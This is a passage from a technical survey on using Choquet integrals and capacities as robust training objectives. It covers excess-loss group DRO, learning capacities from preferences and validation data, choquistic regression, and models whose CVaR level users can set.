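A dean prefers student F to student E, because language matters more for a student who is good at mathematics, but prefers G to H. All four students' marks rank the subjects in the same order, so a Choquet integral gives them the same weights. The marks also change by the same amounts from E to F as from G to H, so no capacity can represent both preferences. If a 14 in mathematics counts as 16 on the common scale, mathematics is no longer below statistics for E and F, and a suitable capacity exists.

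Losses on different groups may not be comparable even when they are computed with the same formula. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (Konti, Tschand and colleagues, 2026) studies patients who had undergone different combinations of medical tests. Patients with less informative tests have a higher loss even under the best possible model. Group DRO may therefore concentrate on a group whose loss cannot be reduced further and neglect groups on which the model could still improve.

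Their solution is to rank groups by excess loss, which is a group's loss minus the lowest loss that the chosen class of models can achieve on it. The table shows this ranking for the capacity with μ(AB) = 0.6.

| Group | Loss | Lowest achievable loss | Excess loss | Weight when ranked by loss | Weight when ranked by excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
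| C | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Group A has the highest loss but little room for improvement, so its weight falls from 0.5 to 0.1. The change subtracts fixed numbers from the losses, which only shifts an objective with an additive capacity, such as ERM, by a constant and doesn't affect its minimizer.

The lowest achievable loss is unknown, so Konti and colleagues estimate it by nested cross-validation. For each group, they hold out part of the data, choose and train a model on the rest, and measure its loss on the held-out part. They choose the model by an inner round of cross-validation, because choosing and evaluating it on the same patients would make the estimate too low. They then average the losses over the held-out parts and subtract a margin for sampling error, because an estimate that is too high would hide some of the group's excess loss. Errors in these estimates matter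 only if they differ between groups, because they can then change the ranking.

The margin can cause unequal errors because it is larger for small groups. In a heart-disease dataset from four hospitals, the margin lowered the estimate for the smallest hospital, with 123 patients, from 0.238 to 0.076. Konti and colleagues compared group DRO on raw losses with group DRO on excess losses, using the same network. The table shows the worst group's excess loss on test data.

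| Dataset | Ranked by loss | Ranked by excess loss |
|---|---|---|
| US health survey, 3 groups | 0.275 | 0.264 |
| Breast imaging, 6 groups | 0.177 | 0.165 |
| Heart disease, 4 hospitals | 0.197 | 0.276 |

The two improvements are small, and Konti and colleagues did not test any of the differences for significance. The result for the hospitals is hard to interpret because the score relies on the same doubtful estimates. The worst hospital's raw loss actually fell, from 0.589 to 0.558. Excess loss clearly helped on synthetic data, where the achievable losses were known and differed between groups. Excess loss is therefore worth trying when groups differ in predictability and each has enough data for a reliable estimate. For very small groups, a designer should check whether plausible errors in the estimates would change the ranking.

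Subtracting the achievable loss corrects for different starting points but not for different units, such as metres for one group's errors and centimetres for another's. A designer could divide each excess loss by the gap between the achievable loss and the loss of a trivial model that ignores its inputs. A value of 0 would then mean that no improvement is possible, and 1 that the model is no better than the trivial one. These values match the complete success and complete failure that a capacity describes. The ratio is unstable for groups where even the best model barely beats the trivial one.

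Using excess loss also involves a value judgement. Ranking groups by excess loss directs training towards those that training can help, but patients whose tests reveal little still get unreliable predictions, even if their excess loss is zero. These patients need better tests, and any report on the model should still include their raw losses.

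## Learning the capacity from preferences or validation data

Training losses alone are not enough to learn the capacity μ along with the model, because an optimiser that can vary μ will select the capacity that gives the smallest combined loss. A designer who cannot write down a distortion function or list the consequences of each failure therefore needs other information to learn μ.

### Why the training losses are not enough

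For losses of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 on groups A, B and C, the Choquet integral is 0.1 + 0.4 · μ(AB) + 0.4 · μ(A). Lowering either capacity value lowers the objective, so minimising jointly over the model and the capacity sets both values to 0 and reduces the objective to 0.1, the smallest of the three losses. Further training then optimises only the loss on C.

Requiring a submodular capacity does not prevent this. A capacity of 1 for every set that contains C, and 0 for every other set, is additive and therefore submodular, and it also gives 0.1. Restricting the choice to concave distortion functions rules out this extreme, but a concave φ that rises from 0 to 1 never falls below the line φ(t) = t. The optimiser therefore always picks the mean, and joint training reduces to ERM.

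Maximising over the capacity while minimising over the model gives the opposite extreme, the maximum loss. If the designer allows only CVaR at levels up to 0.9, the maximisation always selects 0.9.

Self-paced learning uses the optimistic collapse on purpose. *Self-Paced Multi-Task Clustering* (2018) gives the standard objective, which training minimises over both the model and a weight vᵢ between 0 and 1 for each example:

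Σ vᵢℓᵢ − λ Σ vᵢ

For a fixed model, the best weight is 1 if ℓᵢ ≤ λ and 0 otherwise. For the three losses above, setting λ = 0.6 gives B and C a weight of 1 and A a weight of 0. Training starts with a small λ and raises it until every example has weight 1.

Hard-example mining does the reverse and focuses on the examples with the largest losses. *Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning* (2018) discusses both methods and notes that hard examples are not always the better choice when the data contain outliers or noise. A loss of 0.9 may come from a neglected group or from a wrong label, and the loss does not show which. Learning a capacity therefore requires more information, such as people's preferences, labelled outcomes or separate validation data.

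### Turning preferences into constraints

Suppose a designer prefers a model with losses of (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) to one with (0.9, 0.3, 0.3). The first profile scores 0.5 under any capacity, and the second scores 0.3 + 0.6 · μ(A). The preference therefore implies 0.5 ≤ 0.3 + 0.6 · μ(A), so μ(A) is at least 1/3.

A designer's comparison of any two loss profiles gives a linear constraint on the capacity, because the Choquet integral of a fixed profile is linear in the capacity's values. The constraint is an inequality if the designer prefers one profile and an equation if the designer is indifferent. For example, if the designer considers losses of (0.9, 0.3, 0.3) on three groups exactly as bad as a loss of 0.6 on every group, then 0.3 + 0.6μ(A) = 0.6, where A contains only the first group, so μ(A) = 0.5.

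Grabisch, Kojadinovic and Meyer (2008), in *A review of methods for capacity identification*, describe how to collect such statements in one optimisation problem. They work with criteria for which higher is better, so the preference inequalities change direction for losses. The unknowns are the capacity values, and every requirement is linear in them:

- Monotonicity: μ(S ∪ {i}) ≥ μ(S) for every set S and every item i outside it, with μ = 1 for the full set.
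- Preferences: if the designer prefers profile ℓ to profile ℓ′, then C(ℓ′) − C(ℓ) ≥ δ, where δ is the smallest difference that the designer considers meaningful.
- Importance: a statement that A matters more than B becomes an inequality between their Shapley values.
- Submodularity: μ(S ∪ {i}) + μ(S ∪ {j}) ≥ μ(S ∪ {i, j}) + μ(S) for every pair of items i and j outside S.

Submodularity, which Grabisch and colleagues do not impose, adds 6 inequalities for three groups and 11,520 for ten. It also makes most of the monotonicity constraints redundant. A group adds least to the capacity when it joins last, so only that step needs checking, which takes 10 inequalities for ten groups instead of 5,120. The submodular 2-additive form from the last section is much smaller. For ten groups, it has 55 non-negative weights that sum to 1 and no other structural constraints.

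As an example, let A and B again be two kinds of image noise and C motion blur. The designer gives three answers:

1. (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) is better than (0.9, 0.3, 0.3), so μ(A) ≥ 1/3.
2. Complete failure on B alone is as bad as complete failure on C alone, so μ(B) = μ(C).
3. (0.8, 0.8, 0.2) is better than (0.8, 0.2, 0.8) by at least 0.06. These profiles score 0.2 + 0.6 · μ(AB) and 0.2 + 0.6 · μ(AC), so μ(AC) ≥ μ(AB) + 0.1.

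No fixed group weights fit the last two answers, because equal weights on B and C would make AB and AC equally bad. The answers therefore show that some failures overlap, but they only loosely constrain the capacity. Even with submodularity, μ(A) can be anything from 1/3 to 0.9, so a model with losses of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1 on groups A, B and C can score anything from 0.37 to 0.82.

### Choosing among the capacities that fit

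The designer needs a rule for choosing one of these capacities. One option is a linear program that maximises the smallest gap between a preferred profile and the one it was preferred to. Another is a quadratic program that finds the capacity closest to that of the mean. The table shows the results of both for the three answers, measuring distance by the sum of squared differences between capacity values.

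| Set | Mean | Closest to the mean | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.333 | 0.383 | 0.667 |
| B (same for C) | 0.333 | 0.358 | 0.333 to 0.667 |
| AB | 0.667 | 0.642 | 0.667 |
| AC | 0.667 | 0.742 | 1 |
| BC | 0.667 | 0.717 | 0.667 to 1 |

The closest capacity corresponds to the objective

0.283·ℓ_A + 0.258·ℓ_B + 0.358·ℓ_C + 0.1·max(ℓ_A, ℓ_B)

This solution explains the answers by a single overlap between A and B, the smallest that fits them. The largest-gap solution is far more extreme. Under it, failing on B adds nothing once the model has failed on A, and failing on A and C is as bad as failing on everything. Three mild answers do not justify such an extreme capacity, and the linear program leaves some of the capacity's values undetermined.

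Grabisch and colleagues found the same pattern in a made-up ranking of seven students by their marks in five subjects. The linear program gave statistics a Shapley value of 0.45 and probability a value of 0, while a minimum-variance method gave them 0.27 and 0.16. Both reproduced the ranking. After the imaginary decision maker added that statistics matters as much as probability, and economics as much as management, the two methods gave statistics 0.23 and 0.22. So the rule for choosing a solution matters most when the decision maker has given few answers, and a follow-up question can remove much of the difference.

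Kojadinovic's *Minimum variance capacity identification* introduces the minimum-variance method, which selects the "least specific" capacity that agrees with the stated preferences. The objective is strictly convex, so the solution is unique. This method, or choosing the capacity closest to the mean, is a sensible default because it adds little beyond the designer's stated preferences.

Sometimes no 2-additive capacity fits the designer's answers. The answers may contradict each other, or the 2-additive form may have too few parameters, in which case a richer form can help. If even a general capacity fails, the answers may violate comonotonic additivity, as the dean's preferences about students did in the last section. Grabisch and colleagues also describe a softer method, which gives each option a free score, keeps the scores consistent with the ranking, and minimises the squared differences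 between the scores and the integrals. It helps to check which answers the fitted capacity gets wrong, because the designer may want to retract one.

*Choquet integral in decision analysis* (2016) warns that small datasets usually do not determine a capacity precisely. This doesn't necessarily harm predictions, but it makes conclusions drawn from importance and interaction indices meaningless.

The problem is more serious when the integral is a training objective, because training moves the model towards profiles that score well under the objective, and these may be very different from the profiles the designer compared. As a safeguard, the designer can solve only two linear programs to find the lowest and highest scores that any compatible capacity gives the trained model. If the range is as wide as 0.37 to 0.82, the designer can compare the model's profile with an alternative, add the resulting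 preference as a constraint and train again.

A more cautious designer can train on the highest score that any compatible capacity gives. This again maximises over the capacity, but the answers now limit how pessimistic the score can be. The objective is convex if all the compatible capacities are submodular, but it is generally no longer a Choquet integral.

### Learning a distortion function from choices

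Specifying a distortion function φ takes fewer answers. The most direct question is what loss on every item would be as bad as a loss of 1 on a tenth of the items and 0 on the rest. The answer is φ(0.1). If a designer answers 0.25 for a tenth and 0.75 for a half, joining these points and the endpoints φ(0) = 0 and φ(1) = 1 with straight lines gives slopes of 2.5, 1.25 and 0.5. The slopes decrease, so φ is concave. But few people can confidently name an exact point of indifference, and choosing between two options is easier.

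*Eliciting Risk Aversion with Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Interactive Questioning* (2023) infers risk measures built from CVaRs in this way, but presumes that the person always acts optimally. Liu, Liu and Wei (2026), in *A Noise-Robust Elicit-to-Optimize Framework for Distortion Riskmetrics via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, allow for mistakes. Their method works as follows:

1. List some candidate distortion functions and give them equal probabilities.
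2. Take the two most probable candidates and find the question that best separates them. This is a pair of loss distributions that the two candidates rank in opposite orders, by wide margins. In a small share of rounds, use two random candidates instead.
3. After the person chooses, multiply the probability of every candidate that agrees with the choice by about 0.55 and that of every other candidate by about 0.45. Then rescale the probabilities to sum to 1.
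4. Repeat until the probabilities settle.

The factor of 0.55 reflects a cautious assumption that people choose the option they prefer at least 55% of the time. When a question separates two candidates, the answer changes the odds between them by a factor of only 1.22, so one mistaken answer has little effect. If someone chooses the preferred option 60% of the time, 100 such questions give about 60 answers for the right candidate and 40 against, which makes the odds in its favour about 55 to 1.

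This agrees with the experiments, in which simulated investors chose between portfolios based on historical data for 100 American stocks. With 19 candidates, the method found the right one within about 100 rounds, even when the simulated investor chose consistently only 60% of the time. Liu and colleagues also prove that the probability of the right candidate approaches 1 exponentially fast. But with the experimental settings, their bound guarantees nothing until the number of questions exceeds a hundred billion, so the evidence for practical use comes from the simulations.

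The participants were all simulated, and people would tire long before the hundredth pair of loss tables. When the simulated investor used CVaR at level 0.95, which was not on the candidate list, the method returned level 0.9. As a training objective, that would give the very worst losses half the intended weight. The 19 candidates also include quantiles and measures of spread, which a designer who wants a convex objective should leave out. A short list of concave functions with clearly different tail weights would probably need far fewer questions.

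*Learning Social Welfare Functions* (2024) studies the related problem of inferring from past decisions how a decision maker combines different people's utilities. It assumes the decision maker uses a weighted power mean, whose exponent controls how much the worst-off count. Such means are closely related to the quasi-sums in the second section and are generally not Choquet integrals.

### Choquistic regression

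Past decisions can also take the form of labelled examples, each with several scores and a yes-or-no outcome. Fallah Tehrani, Cheng and colleagues (2012), in *Learning Monotone Nonlinear Models using the Choquet Integral*, learn a capacity from such data with a method called choquistic regression. It replaces the weighted sum in logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, with a Choquet integral:

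P(yes) = 1 / (1 + exp(−γ · (C(x) − β)))

The vector x contains the example's attributes, scaled from 0 to 1 so that higher values always favour a yes. The threshold β is the score at which yes and no are equally likely, and γ controls how sharply the probability changes around it. With C(x) = 0.62, β = 0.5 and γ = 10, the probability of a yes is 0.77. An additive capacity gives ordinary logistic regression.

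Training chooses μ, β and γ to make the observed labels as likely as possible, subject to monotonicity. A penalty on the absolute values of the Möbius coefficients pushes many of them to zero. Learning the capacity does not cause a collapse here, because scores that are too low make the observed labels less likely, as do scores that are too high.

Fallah Tehrani and colleagues tested the method on nine datasets with 120 to 1,728 examples and four to eight attributes, and averaged the results over 100 random splits. When trained on 80% of the data, it made fewer errors than logistic regression on all nine datasets. The table shows error rates on four of them. "Limited interactions" means that cross-validation chose the size of the largest group of attributes that could interact.

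| Task | Examples | Attributes | Logistic regression | Choquistic, general capacity | Choquistic, limited interactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House prices | 120 | 8 | 16.2% | 21.9% | 14.2% |
| Breast cancer recurrence | 286 | 7 | 27.7% | 28.5% | 25.0% |
| Job applicants | 488 | 4 | 6.6% | 6.6% | 5.4% |
| Car evaluation | 1,728 | 6 | 13.3% | 2.7% | 2.7% |

The car result shows how much interactions can matter, although another flexible method, which grows trees of logistic models, reached 0.9%. But on the house prices, 96 training examples were far too few for a general capacity, which has 254 free values with eight attributes. The smaller differences deserve some caution because the authors appear to have picked the penalty strength in hindsight, an advantage plain logistic regression did not have.

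Hüllermeier and Fallah Tehrani, in *On the VC-Dimension of the Choquet Integral*, explain why a general capacity overfits easily. The VC dimension of a class of classifiers is the largest number of examples for which the class can produce every possible labelling. Classifiers that threshold a Choquet integral of ten attributes have a VC dimension between 252 and 1,024, compared with 11 for linear classifiers.

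The lower bound comes from the 252 examples in which five of the ten attributes are 1 and the rest are 0. Each example's score is the capacity of the set of five attributes that are 1. No set of five contains another, so monotonicity does not link their capacities, and each can be above or below the threshold independently of the others.

Submodularity does not remove this flexibility. Under the quadratic distortion function, every set of five has a capacity of 0.75. Small enough changes to these values keep the capacity submodular and can put each set on either side of a threshold of 0.75. Restricting interactions to pairs lowers the guaranteed minimum from 252 to 45. The two authors note that the VC dimension describes a worst case, and that methods with a very high VC dimension can still work well with suitable penalties.

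Choquistic regression could in principle also learn a capacity over losses, with the group losses of earlier models as attributes and reviewers' decisions to accept or reject those models as labels. But an organisation with ten groups would need hundreds of such decisions to fit a general capacity, and few organisations will have more than a handful. Comparisons between hypothetical loss profiles are much easier to obtain.

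### Sparse and neural versions

The penalty in choquistic regression already makes the capacity sparse, so few of its coefficients differ from zero. *Effective and Interpretable Information Aggregation with Capacity Networks* (2022) lists earlier work that built Choquet integrals into larger models to learn from pairwise preferences, replace the pooling layers of image networks and combine classifiers.

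*Data Fusion and Contrastive Alignment for Unconstrained IR Molecular Structure Elucidation* (2026) combines the outputs of several expert subnetworks with a pairwise Choquet integral. Training starts with equal expert weights and zero interactions, so the integral is initially the mean of the outputs. Interactions appear only if the data support them.

*CHOQOLATE* builds an image classifier from two layers of 2-additive integrals. The first combines scores for concepts such as "muzzle" or "license plate" into a few nodes, and the second combines the nodes into a score for each class. The model applies a softmax to unconstrained parameters, one for each weight on the inputs, minima and maxima. This keeps the weights valid, because they are positive and sum to one, while ordinary gradient descent adjusts the parameters.

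For a single integral with value C, the derivative with respect to the stored number behind weight wᵢ is

wᵢ · (value of term i − C)

In the classifier, the prediction error multiplies this expression and determines its sign. Because wᵢ is a factor, a weight close to zero hardly changes during training, so the trained classifier uses only a few concepts.

With eight nodes, the model reached 64.2% accuracy at recognising types of places in COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, while the best of four other interpretable models reached 56.9%. On a task with 200 bird species, it came second, with 34.2% against 35.8% for the best model. Adding pairwise interaction terms to the model with the softmax left accuracy on COCO essentially unchanged at 64.9%, while the pairwise model without the softmax reached only 56.9%. The softmax's constraint on the weights therefore seems to have mattered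 more than the ability to express interactions.

The same model can also reduce reliance on misleading features. Deleting the background concepts after training raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 46.5% to 68.3%, close to the 67.3% for group DRO in the same comparison, though both figures vary by about 10 points between runs. On CelebA, group DRO did better, with 47.2% against 37.8%. Deleting concepts requires no group labels, but someone has to know which concepts are misleading.

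All these systems learn capacities over features, concepts or the outputs of subnetworks. *A Flexible Class of Dependence-aware Multi-Label Loss Functions* (2020) comes closer to robust training. It uses the integral to combine how correct a prediction is on each of an example's labels, so the capacity is part of the loss. But no published system seems to learn a general capacity over training losses.

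Some of these techniques would also work for losses. A softmax can keep the weights of the submodular 2-additive form valid. Starting near the mean and penalising interactions also make sense.

The training signal does not carry over when the integral is itself the objective, because no prediction error multiplies the derivative above. Gradient descent then lowers the weight of every term above the integral's current value and raises the weight of every term below it. Weight moves steadily towards the smallest losses, which is the collapse described at the start of this section.

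### Selecting a few parameters on validation data

The remaining option is to train models under several capacities and compare them on data that training did not use. This is a bilevel problem, meaning that one optimisation problem contains another. If λ stands for the parameters of the capacity, such as a CVaR level and the weight on the mean, the problem is:

- Inner problem: for each λ, find the model θ(λ) that minimises the Choquet integral of the training losses under the capacity μ_λ.
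- Outer problem: choose the λ for which θ(λ) has the lowest validation score V.

V must be the same for every λ, because if it used μ_λ, the outer problem would again favour the most optimistic capacity. *Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning* treats example weighting as a form of meta-learning and cites earlier work that used validation loss as the outer objective.

A small example shows how much the learned capacity depends on the validation data. A model predicts a single number θ for everyone. The correct value is 0 for group A, which makes up 90% of the training data, and 1 for group B. With squared error, the group losses are θ² and (1−θ)². We fix μ(A) at 0.9 and choose μ(B) between 0.1 and 1 in the outer problem.

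When μ(B) is at most 0.5, the inner problem gives θ = μ(B). When μ(B) is above 0.5, θ stays at 0.5, because a larger θ would make A the worse group. The table shows the outer problem's solution when V is the mean loss on validation data with different shares of B.

| Share of B in validation data | Selected μ(B) | θ | Loss on A | Loss on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
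| 30% | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| 50% | 0.5 or more | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

If the validation data have the same mix as the training data, the search selects μ(B) = 0.1, which is ERM. It can find a more cautious capacity only if the validation data contain the expected shift or if the score V emphasises bad outcomes, for example by measuring the loss of the worst group. Choosing such a score also expresses a preference, so a designer who uses validation data still has to decide what matters.

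A designer who knows that B will make up 30% of future cases can use an ordinary average with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, which gives the same model without a search for a capacity. Selecting a capacity is more useful when the data could shift in several directions and the designer does not know which. With data from several hospitals, for example, the designer can leave out one hospital at a time, train on the others and average the scores on the hospitals left out. This imitates deployment at a new hospital, though only one that resembles those in the data. For image corruptions, the designer can select λ on some families of corruption and test the final model on others.

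The main reason to search over only a few parameters is the number of training runs required. Five CVaR levels and four weights on the mean make 20 combinations, or 60 training runs with three random seeds each. Leaving out each of four hospitals in turn raises this to 240. A submodular 2-additive capacity on ten groups has 54 free values, and trying three settings for each would take about 6 × 10²⁵ runs.

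Using gradients to search for λ can in principle take less computation. It requires computing how a small change in λ affects the fully trained model, which involves second derivatives or a record of the training run. A common approximation computes the effect after only one training step, but a capacity that helps after one step may not be the best one after full training.

The example also shows a problem specific to Choquet objectives. Changing μ(B) between 0.5 and 1 does not change θ, so a gradient search that starts at 0.8 never moves, even if the validation data favour 0.3. A coarse grid search avoids this problem.

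Small validation sets also limit how reliably a capacity can be chosen. If the worst group has 56 validation images and true accuracy on it is 80%, the measured accuracy has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. If 20 equally good settings had independent errors, the best score among them would be about 10 points too high. Testing every setting on the same images correlates the errors and makes this bias smaller, but the best score is still too optimistic. The designer should therefore prefer the simplest capacity among those with similar scores and measure the final model on test data not used for training or selection.

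## Leaving the degree of caution open until the model is used

The developer who chooses a capacity is often not the person who will use the model. The developer can instead train one model for a range of capacities and let the user choose among them later.

Singh, Chau and colleagues developed this idea for domain generalisation in *Domain Generalisation via Imprecise Learning* (2024). Domain generalisation means training a model on data from several environments so that it also works in new ones. In their example, an engineer trains a model on data from European hospitals without knowing where doctors will use it. A doctor at a similar hospital may want good average performance, while one at a very different hospital may want protection against the worst case. Singh and colleagues argue that the doctor should make this choice.

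### The CVaR level as an input

The loss profile lists the mean loss in each environment. Singh and colleagues combine these losses with CVaR at level α, which ranges from their mean at α = 0 to their maximum at α = 1. The network receives α alongside the input x, so its prediction h(x, α) can vary with α.

The last section's example of predicting a single number under squared error can be extended to ten environments, where the correct value is 0 in nine and 1 in the tenth. As long as the tenth has the largest loss, CVaR gives it a weight of 0.1/(1−α), capped at 1. As before, the best prediction equals this weight until the weight reaches 0.5.

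| Level α | Best prediction | Loss in the nine environments | Loss in the tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| 0.75 | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| 0.8 or more | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A model's regret at a level is its CVaR minus the lowest CVaR that any model achieves at that level. Its maximum regret is its largest regret over all the levels the user might choose. Always predicting 0.1 has a maximum regret of 0.56, because its worst-case loss is 0.81 and the lowest achievable is 0.25. Always predicting 0.5 has a maximum regret of 0.16, and the best fixed prediction, 0.41, still has a maximum regret of 0.10. A model that learns how the best prediction depends on α has no regret at any level.

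### Training one set of parameters for all levels

The basic training method is older. Brault, Lambert and colleagues (2018), in *Infinite Task Learning in RKHSs*, learned functions whose output varies with a parameter of the loss, and Dosovitskiy and Djolonga (2020), in *You Only Train Once*, trained a single deep network on a distribution of losses. For CVaR, each training step works as follows:

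1. Draw a level α at random.
2. Feed α to the network along with every example, and compute the mean loss in each environment.
3. Combine these losses using CVaR at the same α.
4. Update the network's parameters to lower the result.

*Training Over a Distribution of Hyperparameters for Enhanced Performance and Adaptability* (2024) uses this recipe for classification with imbalanced classes and tunes the extra input after training. The search over capacities in the last section would take much less compute with the same method, because a developer could compare many levels on validation data after one training run.

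*Loss-Conditional PINNs for Parametric PDE Families* (2026), a paper on networks that solve differential equations, points out that appending a parameter like α to the input only shifts the biases of the first layer. Singh and colleagues instead use layers that let α rescale and shift the network's internal activations.

A flexible enough network can make the best prediction at each level without sacrificing any other, so the distribution of α hardly matters as long as it covers every level. In practice the levels share parameters, so improving the prediction at one level can worsen it at another. Drawing α uniformly gives every level equal weight, which Singh and colleagues consider a definite belief about the user rather than ignorance. At every step, their algorithm, imprecise risk optimisation (IRO), chooses a new distribution that makes the average gradient as short as possible.

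Suppose a network has two parameters, and the gradient of the objective is (9, 0) at level 0 and (−3, 4) at level 1. With equal weights, the average gradient is (3, 2). A small step against it improves the objective at level 0 but slightly worsens it at level 1. Weights of 0.325 and 0.675 give the shortest weighted average, (0.9, 2.7), and a small step against it improves both objectives at the same rate.

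Singh and colleagues prove that a small enough step of this kind improves the model without making any level worse. The practical algorithm only approximates this, because it considers only beta distributions, a two-parameter family on the interval from 0 to 1, and estimates the gradients from a limited number of sampled levels. Sampling more levels improves the estimates but proportionally increases the computation per step.

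### What the optimality result guarantees

Singh and colleagues aim for a model that is C-Pareto optimal, meaning that no other model in its class is at least as good at every level and better at some level. They prove that if the class contains a model that is optimal at every level, every C-Pareto optimal model is optimal at every level.

That condition is demanding. If the network in the example ignored α, always predicting 0.1 would be C-Pareto optimal, since any other prediction is worse at level 0. But that prediction has a maximum regret of 0.56. For a network of limited flexibility, C-Pareto optimality is therefore weak evidence of how well the model serves a particular user. IRO also searches only for small improvements, so it can stop at a model that is not C-Pareto optimal.

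Singh and colleagues also bound the error at the user's chosen level of caution, and the bound shrinks with more data and more sampled levels. But the proof assumes that the aggregation is linear in the losses. CVaR is linear only while the ranking of the losses stays the same, so the bound does not cover the CVaR objective in their experiments.

### Regret in the synthetic and bike rental experiments

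In the synthetic task, the model predicts Y from X in 250 training environments and 250 test environments, with 100 examples in each. Y is a noisy linear function of X, with a slope close to 1 in some environments and close to −1 in others. The real-world task is to predict hourly bike rentals from the weather, using 17,379 observations over two years. The four seasons of the first year are the training environments, and the four seasons of the second year are the test environments.

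The table shows maximum regret over the levels, averaged over five runs. Singh and colleagues ran two separate comparisons on the synthetic task.

| Training method | Synthetic, first comparison | Synthetic, second comparison | Bike rentals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average case, no input for α | 6.18 | – | 4.81 |
| Worst case, no input for α | 2.01 | – | 0.66 |
| α as an input, drawn uniformly | – | 0.94 | 0.72 |
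| α as an input, IRO | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.42 |

IRO had the lowest maximum regret each time, but the results on synthetic data are hard to interpret. The paper says the two kinds of slope are equally likely. A slope near 0 would then minimise both the average and the worst squared error, so average-case training should have had little regret at any level. Its reported regret of 6.18 suggests that the simulation differed from this description.

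On the bike data, worst-case training removed most of the regret of average-case training, so the gain from the input was modest. At high levels, IRO beat models trained for those levels. Singh and colleagues attribute this to CVaR discarding data from environments with low losses. With four seasons, any level of 0.75 or more uses only the worst season at each training step, whereas a model trained on all levels also learns from the other three.

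### Colored MNIST

Colored MNIST is a set of handwritten digits in red or green. The task is to tell digits 0–4 (negative) from 5–9 (positive), but the labels are noisy, so a digit's shape predicts its label correctly only 75% of the time. Colour also predicts the label, but how it does so varies between environments. Let e be the share of red images with a positive label. Seven of the ten training environments have e between 0.01 and 0.14, so red images there are usually negative. The other three have e = 0.58, 0.7 and 0.99.

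Singh and colleagues tested the models on eleven environments, with e from 0 to 1. A model's regret in an environment is the best possible accuracy there minus the model's accuracy. The table shows each model's maximum regret over the eleven environments. The regrets reported in the paper for ERM and group DRO are one point higher than its accuracies imply, so the table shows recalculated values.

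| Method | Accuracy at e = 0 | At e = 0.5 | At e = 1 | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 96.1% | 59.2% | 28.3% | 71.7 |
| Group DRO | 54.1% | 64.5% | 75.5% | 45.9 |
| α as an input, drawn uniformly | 96.0% | 63.1% | 68.3% | 31.7 |
| α as an input, IRO | 95.8% | 69.5% | 70.3% | 29.7 |
| Best possible | 100% | 75% | 100% | 0 |

ERM relies on colour and fails when the colours reverse. Group DRO does better on the reversed colours but loses most of the benefit of colour at e = 0. IRO appears to avoid this trade-off, but its row combines results from a low α where red usually means negative with results from a high α elsewhere. The comparison therefore assumes the user knows which kind of environment the model faces.

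A user with that knowledge could also keep two ordinary models, using ERM for e up to 0.4 and group DRO for the rest. Based on the paper's accuracies, this pair would have a maximum regret of 24.5, compared with 29.7 for IRO. But IRO is more accurate in the intermediate environments, for example by 5 points at e = 0.5. The experiment is good evidence for leaving the choice open, but weaker evidence that a single model with a continuous input is the best way to do it.

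No setting of α can protect against a shift that the training environments do not represent at all. In a harder version of the task, with e = 0.1 and 0.2 in training and e = 0.9 in testing, IRO reached only 28.4% accuracy, about the same as ERM's 27.9%. Every mixture of the training environments has e between 0.1 and 0.2, so relying on colour reduces even the maximum loss. Adding a penalty on the variance of the losses across environments raised accuracy to 71.4%. The objective is then no longer a Choquet integral, because doubling every loss would double a Choquet integral but quadruples the variance.

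### Adjustable caution in generative models

Liu and colleagues, whose language models with fixed CVaR levels appeared in the section on distortion functions, also trained a single model that takes the level as an input. The training levels were the worst 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of responses. The table shows scores for Pythia-70M at two levels not used in training. Higher scores are better.

| Model | Avoiding harm, worst 20% | Avoiding harm, worst 80% | Film reviews, worst 20% | Film reviews, worst 80% |
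|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level only stated in the prompt, no training | 0.98 | 1.63 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| One model trained on the worst 10% | 8.48 | 9.14 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| A separate model for each level | 8.58 | 9.21 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| One model with the level as an input | 8.54 | 9.19 | 0.67 | 0.90 |

The adjustable model nearly matched the separately trained ones, with about 1% more parameters and 8% more training time than a single fixed model. But for avoiding harm, the fixed model trained on the worst 10% was almost as good at both levels, so a user would gain little from adjusting the caution. On film reviews, the difference was larger but noisy at the worst 80%. A developer should therefore first train one average-case and one cautious model. If the cautious model does nearly as well on average, an adjustable one is unnecessary.

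Liu and colleagues also tested how many sets of extra parameters the model needs. A small network mixes these sets according to the chosen level of caution. On the worst 20% of responses in the harm task, the model scored 7.34 with one set, 8.54 with five and 8.49 with 32, so a few sets were enough here but one was clearly too few.

Users of some generative models can make the same choice without any new training. *Risk-Averse Inference-Time Diffusion Model Alignment with Finite-Sample Guarantees* (2026) studies diffusion models, which generate data by gradually removing noise. It leaves the pretrained model unchanged and steers each generation towards a low value of a mixture of mean and CVaR. The user can adjust the weight on CVaR, and the extra computation happens during generation instead of training.

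### Who chooses the level

A model with adjustable caution makes sense when the developer cannot ask the user what to optimise, or when users disagree. Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025) note in their follow-up paper, *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, that the developer need not prepare for every preference if the two can communicate. They study forecasters who can give only a range of probabilities, such as a 50–70% chance of rain. The user tells the forecaster how likely they are to apply each of several aggregation rules, and a randomised scoring rule then rewards an honest report of the whole range.

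If the degree of caution is left open during training, someone still has to choose it when the model is used. Liu and colleagues find no generally accepted procedure for choosing a CVaR level in any field, and Singh and colleagues acknowledge that users may struggle to state their preferences. On Colored MNIST, they suggest a low level if the user expects data like most of the training environments and a high level if the user is unsure. A user who doesn't know which case applies gains little from being able to set the level, so the developer should supply a sensible default.

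An adjustable level also lets users make a model less cautious. For medical, legal and emergency uses, Liu and colleagues recommend restricting users to a range of levels that the developer has validated, and logging their choices.

### From one dial to a general capacity

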